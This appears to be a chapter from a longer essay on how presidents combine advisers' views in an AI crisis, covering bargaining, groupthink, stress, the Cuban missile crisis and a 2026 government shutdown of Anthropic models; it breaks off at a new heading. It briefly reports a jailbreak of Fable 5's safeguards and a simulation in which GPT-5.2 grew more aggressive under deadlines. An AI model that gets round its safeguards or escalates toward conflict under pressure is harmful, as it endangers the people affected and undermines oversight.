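By this point a president may have heard from intelligence chiefs, generals, scientists, company executives and an AI system. Somebody has to combine their advice, and counting votes isn't enough. Suppose three advisers agree that a strike makes sense only if the rival's system is dangerous and bombing would stop it. The intelligence director thinks the system is dangerous but that bombing wouldn't stop it. The Chairman thinks bombing would stop it but doubts the danger. The defense secretary believes both. Two of the three think the system is dangerous and two think bombing would work, but two oppose the strike. If an aide summarizes their views point by point, the president will read a case for an attack that most of the advisers reject.

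### Bargaining between departments

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison described government decisions as the outcome of bargaining. Officials push for what suits their own departments and may end up with a decision none of them would have chosen alone.

Such a compromise can be worse than any of the proposals it combines. With the earlier numbers and a 57 per cent chance that the threat is real, a full strike has an expected gain of 8.5 and doing nothing has a gain of zero. If the advisers settle on bombing half the sites, the chance of stopping the threat falls from 50 to 15 per cent, because the rival can carry on at the other half. The harm from the strike falls only from 20 to 15, because the rival still retaliates. The compromise has an expected loss of about 6.5.

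Allison also adopted a Washington saying, "where you stand depends on where you sit", which implies that diplomats will recommend talks and Pentagon officials will recommend force. Robert Schub tested the idea against 61 occasions, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, when a president and his advisers discussed using force abroad. He compared the positions of the State Department with those of civilians at the Pentagon and found them much the same in nearly half the cases. The Pentagon civilians were more aggressive in 30 per cent and State in 25 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

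The subject officials talked about did depend on their department. Schub collected 5,404 statements and memos by 176 people and trained an algorithm to tell whether each text was mainly about the enemy's forces or its politics, such as how united its leaders were and how much they would endure. Advice from the Pentagon's civilians and the Joint Chiefs was mainly about the enemy's politics in 21 per cent of cases, and advice from the State Department was more than twice as often.

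State Department officials also used about 12 per cent more words that express uncertainty, such as "possibility", than defence officials did, partly because an enemy's politics are harder to observe than its forces. Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defence officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, but a State Department official warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were "still uncertain".

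Schub argues in *Wars of Ignorance* that presidents who sideline their diplomats become more confident without being better informed. His measure of uncertainty is crude, since it only counts words, but the argument matters for an AI crisis because whether Beijing would retaliate for a bombed data centre is a political question. If the secretary of state is on a plane, the president may hear a lot about the target and very little about retaliation, and could mistake the secretary's silence for agreement.

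### Pressure to agree

The psychologist Irving Janis worried about the opposite of bargaining, which he called "groupthink" in 1972: members of a close group value agreement so much that they stop testing their plans. His best-known case was the Bay of Pigs invasion. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in Kennedy's White House, had opposed it in a memo but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for keeping quiet.

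Later research has cast doubt on Janis's theory of groupthink. Janis chose his examples of failure knowing how they had ended, and documents released afterwards suggest that Kennedy was also worried about the political damage of cancelling the plan to invade Cuba, which he had inherited from Eisenhower. In laboratory experiments, friendly groups don't consistently make worse decisions than other groups. The evidence is stronger that groups consider fewer options when the leader announces a preference at the start. A president can avoid this simply by speaking last.

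The political scientists Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne describe "polythink", the opposite of groupthink, in which advisers disagree so widely that the group stalls or settles for the little they agree on. A president whose advisers define superintelligence differently seems at least as likely to face polythink as groupthink.

Groups can also fail without any pressure to agree, because members spend their time discussing what everybody already knows. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts so that no member had them all, fewer than a quarter did, although the members could have worked out the answer by pooling what they knew. A later analysis of 65 such studies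 found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the right answer.

Governments divide information this way to keep it secret. In the earlier example, the analyst who knows about the arms imports and the one who knows about the air force exercises might attend the same meeting and discuss only the newspaper reports they have both read.

### Whether discussion corrects hawkish bias

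Several habits of mind make conflict more likely. People take bigger risks when they are losing. They are quicker to think an act was deliberate if it did a lot of harm. They think less of a proposal when an opponent makes it, even if they would have made it themselves. An AI attack of unknown origin could trigger all three, for instance if the government had just lost a power grid and China offered a joint shutdown.

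Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne ran three large online experiments to see whether groups correct these biases. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) reports that groups were just as biased as individuals, and that having a leader rather than deciding as equals made no significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette that people's willingness to take risks when they are losing may even grow when they decide together.

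This makes sense if the members' errors are all in the same direction, because averaging removes errors only when some people guess too high and others too low. If five advisers each overstate the danger by 15 percentage points, their average is also 15 points too high. However, the participants were not officials, and they had no staff or expertise and nothing at stake. The experiments show that discussion alone is a poor safeguard, but they don't show how well a practised cabinet would do.

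Records of real meetings suggest the choice of advisers matters more. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected notes and transcripts of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was from details such as party, education and combat experience, using Cold War surveys of American foreign policy professionals with similar backgrounds. They then counted 702 hostile decisions about adversaries, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 cooperative ones.

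Meetings produced more hostile decisions when hawkish advisers did more of the talking. Going from the most dovish set of advisers to the most hawkish raised the expected number of hostile decisions per meeting from 0.14 to 0.42. The president's own hawkishness made no clear difference, though with only eight presidents this result is weak. Advisers differed far more within administrations than between them, so presidents were not just hiring people who agreed with them. The meetings were not a formality either, since presidents asked for information or advice in about a third of their remarks, and participants openly disagreed in 64 per cent of a sample of meetings.

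The threefold increase compares two extremes, and a typical change of personnel would have a much smaller effect. An estimate based on biography will also be wrong about many individuals. Still, the finding held in crises as well as in ordinary times. Two presidents with identical intelligence about a rival's AI might decide differently because different advisers were in the Situation Room.

### The leader's own experience

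Presidents who know little about foreign affairs often promise to appoint people who know a lot. Elizabeth Saunders (2017) argues in *No Substitute for Experience* that this doesn't work, comparing the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003. Several of the same people, including Dick Cheney and Colin Powell, held senior posts during both wars, but the two presidents had different experience. George H. W. Bush had run the CIA and served as vice president, while his son had been governor of Texas.

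Saunders thinks an experienced president knows which questions to ask and notices what is missing. Advisers who expect this prepare more thoroughly. Experience also helps a president use conflicting advice, while a novice is more likely to prefer a plan that sounds certain. In Saunders's account, George W. Bush's inexperience made his advisers' biases worse, and the risks of occupying Iraq got too little attention.

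Two wars are a small sample, and they differed in more than who was president, since the elder Bush was only trying to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Jost and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the meetings they studied and found that hawkish advisers had as much influence over experienced presidents as over inexperienced ones. The two findings could both be true, because an experienced president may be just as easy to persuade to fight but better at checking the plan.

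A president's experience may help less than usual with AI. Saunders notes that expertise seldom transfers between subjects; even chess masters lose their advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A president who has spent years dealing with China might spot a weak argument about Beijing's intentions but miss one about whether a model can copy itself. No president has dealt with a confirmed superintelligence, so advisers would face less scrutiny on the points where they are least sure.

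### Who sets the agenda

Besides giving advice, advisers influence decisions by controlling the agenda and by applying political pressure, according to Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, in *The Role of Advisors*. The order in which a group discusses its options can be enough to settle the outcome. Suppose three officials rank a strike, sabotage and talks like this:

| Official | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
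|---|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary | Strike | Sabotage | Talks |
| Intelligence director | Sabotage | Talks | Strike |
| Secretary of state | Talks | Strike | Sabotage |

Two of the three advisers prefer a strike to sabotage, two prefer sabotage to talks, and two prefer talks to a strike. If the chair compares strike with sabotage and then the winner with talks, the group chooses talks. If the chair starts with talks and strike, it chooses sabotage, and if the chair starts with sabotage and talks, it chooses a strike. The Principals Committee doesn't hold formal votes, but its members drop options that most of them dislike, so the order in which they compare options can still determine the result. It would be safer to keep every option under consideration until the end.

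An AI warning must also get onto the president's agenda. Neil Snyder, who studied the issues raised at presidential meetings of the National Security Council from 1947 to 1993, notes that presidents can't deal with every question in person. In April 2026 the treasury secretary brought AI to the top of the government.

### The struggle over Mythos

That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic at first offered it to only a few dozen companies, to help them repair important systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of several large banks at short notice to make sure they understood the risk it posed to their security, according to The New York Times' *Bessent and Powell’s A.I. Anxiety*. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was fearmongering or advertising.

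Threats to payment systems helped draw Bessent into AI, and he came to call himself "one of the point people on our AI policy", Semafor reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. He also joined Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on a call with the heads of technology companies, according to an article reposted on Sarkari Forms.

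On 17 April Bessent joined a meeting between Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the two were in court over it. Both sides tried to keep the lawsuit separate from the government's other dealings with the company. A Trump adviser quoted in Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) said the matter had gone up to Wiles because "Everyone's complaining. There's all this drama". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House also asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, apparently for fear that its hacking abilities would reach the wrong people.

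Officials who took the danger seriously still quarrelled about how fast to move and who was in charge. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes Bessent's complaint that Cairncross was too slow, and how the tension became open during the drafting of an executive order on AI. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism* summarises a report of three camps. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter barriers around models like Mythos, in case China got hold of them. Bessent and Wiles wanted companies to let the government examine new models first, on a voluntary basis. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wanted the government not to interfere, so that American firms could beat China. An official told The Daily Beast that Cairncross was "caught in the middle", trying to satisfy industry and protect the government.

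Sacks had left his White House job earlier in the year for a seat on the president's council of science advisers, but he still persuaded Trump to halt the order on 21 May. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced AI, also called Trump, and there were reportedly attempts to get Vance's staff to object, according to Fortune (2026).

Trump later signed an order that set up a voluntary review of future models. This was close to what Bessent and Wiles had wanted and much less than Hegseth wanted. Officials then told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian tester, to stop its similar work while they put the order into effect, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*.

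The contest went on over the summer. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the lead on export controls, and Kahn (2026) reports that these forced Anthropic to disable Mythos for two weeks. Sacks warned that restricting access to the best American models would abandon the strategy Trump had announced a year earlier. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Bessent, Cairncross, Lutnick and the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, had each led part of the response by the time Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October.

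Finance and cybersecurity officials led the response because Mythos first put banks and software at risk. An AI that threatened power plants might bring in the energy secretary instead. The officials who get involved first also help define the problem. A treasury secretary saw Mythos as a risk that banks could reduce by repairing their systems, while a defense secretary saw it as a weapon that China might steal.

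Groupthink describes these months poorly, since the officials agreed on almost nothing. Allison's bargaining model fits better, although the most effective opponent of the May order had no department. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles, a political strategist not usually involved in AI policy, had become one of its main figures by June. Much of this account comes from anonymous officials with their own side to defend. Since nobody was attacking the country, the government could tolerate losing a week. In the first days of an emergency, a late phone call that reverses a decision could leave parts of the government still carrying out the old order.

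### Institutions in China and elsewhere

Tyler Jost compared how governments pass information to their leaders, using data on national security institutions around the world from 1946 to 2015. In the best arrangement, which he calls integrated, departments can reach the leader and check one another's claims. In a siloed system, they report to the leader separately, so nobody corrects their mistakes. In a fragmented system, the leader has largely shut them out. Jost found that leaders with better institutions were less likely to start crises that failed to achieve their aims. Mastro's *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* summarises Jost's argument that the design of these institutions explains misjudgements better than whether a country is a democracy or what its leader is like.

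Two of the main cases come from China. In March 1969 Mao Zedong had his troops ambush a Soviet patrol on a disputed border island, expecting Moscow to ease the pressure on China. Moscow instead built up its forces and hinted at nuclear strikes. By then Mao had purged or silenced much of his foreign ministry. In 1979 Deng Xiaoping invaded Vietnam, partly to make it withdraw from Cambodia. Chinese troops suffered heavy losses and left within a month, while the Vietnamese army stayed in Cambodia for another ten years.

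ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, an interview with Jost, draws a parallel with Lyndon Johnson, who also gradually cut himself off from people who could have told him that the Vietnam War was going badly. Leaders may do this because strong departments can become political rivals. If so, some leaders knowingly accept bad institutions in exchange for political safety at home, and they won't fix them just because someone warns them of the danger. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in such data, since a leader who has already decided on war has a reason to stop listening.

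Xi Jinping has removed several generals from the Central Military Commission since 2023. Officials who have watched this may hesitate to tell him that a laboratory has lost control of an AI model. An American president who calls Beijing should therefore consider that Xi may believe his own assurances and still be wrong. Xi should consider the same about an American president, since American officials have seen the dismissal of a general whose agency doubted the damage to Iran's nuclear sites.

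### Multiple advocacy

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed that presidents should organise disagreement instead of suppressing it. Under his system, "multiple advocacy", supporters of each serious option argue for it in front of the president. The national security advisor manages the process neutrally and makes sure weaker departments have the staff and information to compete. George thought this would work only if the president took part and the advocates had roughly equal power and enough time to answer one another.

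The best-known example is Project Solarium. In the summer of 1953, Eisenhower had three teams each develop a different strategy towards the Soviet Union. They worked for about six weeks and then presented their cases to him and his senior officials on the same day.

The evidence that such care leads to better outcomes is encouraging but indirect. In 1987 Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth rated how well American presidents and their advisers had handled 19 crises, including whether they had considered alternatives and looked for contrary information. Crises handled with better procedure tended to have better results for American interests and less international conflict. But the ratings relied on histories whose writers knew how each crisis had ended, and knowing that a decision succeeded makes it easy to see good procedure behind it. Easier crises may also leave more room for good procedure.

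Saunders objects that George's balance among advisers is unrealistic because some have more power than others. The US government has recently moved further from that balance. In May 2025 Trump cut the Council's staff and made Rubio acting national security advisor while he remained secretary of state. Rubio can hardly be a neutral manager of the competing departments while running one of them.

A smaller version would still help. Each advocate could have ten minutes to speak and five to reply, so four options would take an hour. The most useful rule might be that nobody argues for an option in private after the meeting unless the other advocates can answer. Oppenheimer's committee never saw the chiefs' January paper on the hydrogen bomb, and in May 2026 the officials who had drafted the AI order had to contend with phone calls to the president.

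### Devil's advocates and competing teams

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the favoured plan. In experiments from the 1980s, groups of business students and managers that used one made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with the result. Managers also got faster at using the method with practice, which is a reason to start before a crisis.

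The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people came up with more original ideas after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing someone playing devil's advocate. A devil's advocate could even make listeners surer of their original view, since they felt they had considered the other side. George Ball sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam, but the Johnson White House came to treat him as its official dissenter, which made him easier to ignore. If one principal opposes a strike, the president should hear from that person before appointing a devil's advocate, and either takes perhaps half an hour.

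Competing teams of analysts can catch errors of fact that a debate between principals would miss. When a CIA team tried and failed to prove that the Syrian reactor was something else, the original judgement became more credible. But the quality of a second team's work depends on who is on it. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its view of Soviet aims. Most were already known for thinking that the agency was too relaxed. The panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines but suggested that it might exist anyway. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the number it had.

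Team B took about three months. In an emergency, two small groups could work from the same raw evidence overnight if enough people understood the AI. Staffing is a limit, because taking three of the government's best specialists off the main investigation might delay its findings.

### Structured questions

The easiest remedy is to make everybody answer the same questions. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a "premortem", in which a group imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. In an experiment with 178 people assessing a plan for a flu epidemic, this reduced their confidence in the plan more than simply criticising it did. The experiment didn't measure whether the plan improved.

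More elaborate methods aren't always worth the time they take. Many intelligence agencies teach analysts to draw up a table of competing explanations and mark which pieces of evidence count against each. When the psychologist David Mandel and colleagues tested this on 50 intelligence analysts, those who had learned the method were no more accurate than the rest. Averaging several analysts' estimates and adjusting probabilities that didn't add up correctly, both of which a computer can do in seconds, improved accuracy much more.

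Before anyone speaks, members of the Principals Committee could each write down how likely they think the threat is, how likely the proposed strike is to stop it, what they would do, and what they know that the others may not. This would take about ten minutes. In the example at the start of this section, the president would then see that the intelligence director and the Chairman oppose the strike for different reasons, and could ask the director to explain the danger to the Chairman.

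## Time pressure, stress and panic

Writing down an estimate before a meeting takes ten minutes, but officials who believe an attack is under way may feel they don't have that long. Sometimes they will be right, but more often time may only feel short because they are frightened.

Urgency, stress and panic tend to come together, but they need different remedies. A situation is urgent when an option will close or harm will occur at a certain time. Stress is a person's reaction to the situation. *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986) describes it as the anxiety or fear people feel when they perceive a severe threat to something they value, so two advisers can read the same report and feel very different levels of stress. Panic is the behaviour of a frightened person who seizes a way out without weighing it. Petrov didn't panic in 1983 even though he had only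 minutes to judge his false alarm, while a president might panic even with a year's warning of a rival's superintelligence.

### Hypervigilance

In 1977 Irving Janis, known for his theory of groupthink, and the psychologist Leon Mann described how people cope with a hard choice. When every option looks risky, people usually search carefully if they still hope to find a better one and think they have time to look. If they lose hope, they put the decision off or talk themselves into the option they dislike least. If they have hope but no time, they may become "hypervigilant". Janis, whom George quotes, described someone who "in a panic-like state searches frantically for a way out", jumps between alternatives and grabs one that promises immediate relief. An order to attack could give a president that relief by ending the argument, while a decision to wait would leave everyone as worried as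 before.

Moderate stress can make people more alert and improve their decisions. Beyond some point, stress makes decisions worse. People overlook options, fall back on what worked last time, ignore long-term consequences and stop looking for information because they can't bear the uncertainty. As George warns, this point varies between people and tasks, and even for the same person on different occasions, so nobody can tell a president how much stress is too much.

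The evidence for Janis and Mann's model is mixed. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave students multiple-choice problems and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options. But *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986) surveyed executives from 263 manufacturing companies about opening or expanding factories and found weaker support. Of its four measures of careful thinking, only the number of alternatives considered followed the predicted curve, and only weakly. Such decisions seldom cause terror, so the survey is better evidence about moderate stress than about panic.

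Some leaders have failed to cope. Stalin seems to have been depressed for a time after Germany invaded in 1941, and Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, came close to collapse after the Suez invasion failed in 1956. Colleagues could see that these men were unwell, but it is harder to notice when a president who looks fine has stopped listening. But George cites a project led by Michael Brecher that studied several crises in detail and found that the quality of decisions often stayed high or improved. The researchers had no direct measure of the leaders' stress, so some may have been under only moderate strain.

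A bad first reaction may not matter if the president has time to recover from it. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, Truman first blamed his Republican opponents, then settled down to deal with the problem.

### Threat rigidity

Organisations under threat may also become less flexible. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that such organisations take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on their best-learned response. This "threat-rigidity" thesis rests on a review of earlier research, much of it on individuals in the 1940s and 1950s, rather than on new data.

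Their prediction depends on where the threat seems to come from. If a group blames an outsider and expects to win, its members support the leader and play down dissent. If they blame their own failings or expect to lose, the group becomes less united and the leader's position weaker. A president facing a Chinese superintelligence might therefore hear too few objections, while one facing an AI that had escaped from an American laboratory might have to manage officials who blamed one another.

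Staw and colleagues thought that rigidity, or falling back on familiar responses, works well against a familiar danger but fails when the danger is really new. That distinction matters for AI, but the theory has been tested less than its popularity suggests. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that later researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and done little to develop it. The paper called for clearer evidence about which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

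### July 1914

*The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965), the best-known study of time pressure on governments, covers the weeks between the murder of the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand and the outbreak of the First World War. Holsti used diplomatic documents from Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain. Coders noted when leaders treated time as a factor in a decision and how they described their own and other countries' options. Holsti divided the documents into twelve periods, ranked the periods by how often leaders mentioned time, and tested whether those from 29 July to 4 August ranked higher than those in the month before.

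As war approached in 1914, leaders worried more about time and focused on immediate consequences. They also thought that they and their allies had fewer and fewer options, while their enemies were still free to choose. The Kaiser, for example, told the Tsar that the Tsar could still avert the disaster. If both sides believe the other is freer to act, each waits for the other to stop, and neither feels responsible for what happens.

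Mistakes also went uncorrected. On 25 July the Tsar approved plans to mobilise against Austria and added the Baltic fleet in his own handwriting. None of his ministers pointed out that this would threaten Germany.

Holsti couldn't measure stress directly, so he assumed that it rose as war came nearer. Time really was running out, so leaders who kept mentioning it may have been accurate. They also had a motive to claim that the enemy had left them no choice, though Holsti found the same pattern in private documents as in the others. He also cites a rival view, that governments decide on war by calculation, long before the fighting starts. If so, the haste of the final week was a result of earlier decisions as much as a cause of war.

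One of Holsti's observations about 1914 applies closely to AI. No country could cripple another with a sudden blow, but in the last week before the war leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would. Holsti concluded that leaders must not only be able to delay, but also see an advantage in delaying and believe that the other side does too. A president whose forces could survive any first blow might still feel compelled to strike if neither the president nor the advisers believed the forces would survive.

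### What deadlines do in experiments

Experiments don't show that time pressure reliably makes people more aggressive. The economists Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann had people choose between gambles with and without time pressure. Time pressure didn't change how much risk people took when they could only gain, and it made them more cautious when they could only lose. In a 1986 negotiation experiment, Peter Carnevale and Edward Lawler found that time pressure led to worse deals among people told to look after their own interests, but not among people told to cooperate. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated a famous experiment in which hurried people had seemed more generous, and overall they found almost no difference in generosity between hurried and unhurried people.

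The players in these games had only small sums at stake and commanded no military forces. But the results suggest that GPT-5.2, which became far more aggressive under a deadline in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, may be a poor guide to how people behave under time pressure.

Haste more clearly impairs people's thinking. Grandmasters make more and bigger mistakes in fast chess games than in slow ones. They still play far better than amateurs because they have seen similar positions thousands of times, but nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence. A hurried group is also likely to consider fewer plans, which favors whichever plan is ready first. In a government, that is often a military plan.

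Fear and anger also affect judgment differently. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted nearly 1,000 Americans to dwell on what made them either afraid or angry. Those who dwelt on their fear expected more danger and leaned towards precautions and conciliation, while those who dwelt on their anger expected less danger and favoured harsher policies. A cabinet that has just learned of 26 deaths in Los Angeles might make more dangerous decisions if its fear turns to anger.

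### Public panic and elite panic

Sociologists who have studied disasters since the 1950s have found that people seldom panic, though officials often expect them to. Most people who escaped the World Trade Center in 2001 walked down the stairs in reasonable order, and many stopped to help strangers. Survivors of the 2005 London bombings described far more cooperation than selfishness to the psychologist John Drury and his colleagues.

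People are more likely to rush when they are competing for something scarce. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers hurried to fill their tanks, and most petrol stations in North Carolina ran dry. Drivers who expected others to hoard had a good reason to fill up first. An AI attack on banks or power companies could cause a similar rush.

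Confusing advice also makes people overreact. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, a group of a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left.

The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess used the term "elite panic" for leaders' own fear in a disaster, which is often fear of the public. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the mayor and the police chief repeated rumours, most of which proved false, of murder and rape among people sheltering in the city's stadium. Because officials feared disorder, the mayor ordered police to stop rescuing people who were still trapped and deal with looters.

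During an AI attack, leaders who feared panic might keep it secret, or order something dramatic to show they were in charge. Secrecy can be useful for a few days, as Kennedy found in 1962, but it is harmful if hospitals and power companies need the information to protect themselves. The public would probably cope better with a plain statement of what the government knew and what people should do.

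### Cuba, October 1962

On the morning of 16 October 1962, McGeorge Bundy told President Kennedy that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy kept to his morning schedule and met his advisers just before noon. They spent most of that day discussing air strikes. Before the first meeting ended, Kennedy said the United States would certainly take out the missiles, and that the open question was how much else to bomb.

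Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that any attack had to come before the Soviet missiles in Cuba were ready to fire, because afterwards nobody could promise to destroy them all before the crews launched some. But Kennedy had the advantage that the Soviet government didn't know he had found them, so he could think in private for six days.

By Thursday many of the advisers preferred a naval blockade, which would stop more weapons from arriving and leave open the option of attacking later. Some also disliked the idea of a surprise attack because it would remind the world of Pearl Harbor. But on Friday the Joint Chiefs urged a large surprise air attack, and LeMay said a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The officers were more eager than most of the civilians to start fighting, so Cuba is an exception to Betts's general finding.

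On Sunday Kennedy questioned General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the air strike. Sweeney expected it to succeed but thought some of the known missiles would probably survive. Maxwell Taylor, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the military could destroy at best 90 per cent of the known missiles. According to McNamara's notes of the meeting, those were probably no more than 60 per cent of all the missiles in Cuba. By these figures, the strike would have destroyed at most about 54 per cent of the missiles, and one surviving missile could have destroyed an American city.

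American intelligence also never located the nuclear warheads, and officials couldn't be sure that any had arrived. The Soviet Union had sent more than 150, about 100 of them for short-range weapons that could have destroyed an invasion force on the beaches. Americans did not learn about the short-range warheads until 1992. Many of the plans for an air strike in the first week had an invasion as the next step.

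Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October. On the 28th Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that if he'd had to act in the first 24 hours, he probably wouldn't have chosen as prudently. The recordings of the first day support his claim, though he had a reason to praise his own caution.

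Each extra day gave Kennedy more information but also carried risks, including that of a fatal accident. Some of the missiles became ready to fire while the advisers were still talking, so McNamara's deadline passed and Kennedy had to deal with working missiles. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. The advisers had agreed earlier to bomb the launch site if that happened, but Kennedy held back. The same day American warships dropped small warning charges near a Soviet submarine, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

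Stress affected the advisers too. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, later wrote that fatigue could numb the good sense of normally articulate men. In 1984 a former high official told George that two important members of the group had been unable to cope and had become passive, and that others had noticed and taken over their duties.

### June 2026: from a phone call to a shutdown

No president has had to decide on a military strike against an AI. The closest recent case of a hurried presidential decision about AI is the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's newest models, part of that year's wider struggle over AI policy.

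On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners to defend computer systems, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way round the safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic.

On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and that he did so the same day. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies, but that part of the warning seems to have had much less effect.

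Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that at least five companies besides Amazon had called officials by Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround, but Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one potential jailbreak. Unless the other companies had found the flaw themselves, the six calls gave officials little more evidence than one would have.

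The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. David Sacks wrote that Amodei refused, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) quotes a senior official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

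A source told Axios that the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, without giving details. The letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter was no more specific. It describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws, and says that the model found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find.

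The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Amodei had called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to say the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. The official also said Lutnick was acting at Trump's direction.

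The accounts of that Friday may conflict less than they seem to. Officials could have asked Anthropic all morning to withdraw Fable without calling it a national security threat until 1 p.m. Anthropic could have thought it was discussing a technical point while officials thought it was refusing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue.

The later evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that all eight other models it tried could write the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in that result, but nearly 80 security experts also wrote to the government saying that its models were not uniquely good at such work. Even so, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the company's first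 repairs inadequate and made it do more, according to the US official.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos to a group of American organisations, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it disappeared. A new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests than before. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models.

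### Was it panic?

The 90-minute deadline seems to have come from the White House rather than from the threat. The public had been using Fable for three days. The deadline expired at 2:30 p.m., and the government took almost three more hours to send its letter.

Officials may have had a reason for urgency that they kept to themselves. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said nobody raised this during the talks about the jailbreak. If officials did suspect it, they left out the people best placed to check, since Anthropic was keeping 30 days of Fable customers' data to investigate this kind of misuse.

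In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), sources said the government had hastily used a blunt instrument, export controls, instead of a scalpel. But the administration had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable came out. This is closer to threat rigidity than to hypervigilance, in which people jump from one idea to another, because the officials had an idea ready and used it when something alarming happened. It also fits George's warning that governments in a crisis may apply ready-made plans without adapting them. A legal expert told Herrera and Nolan that the controls rested on powers never designed for publicly available AI.

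### What a shutdown can show about a strike

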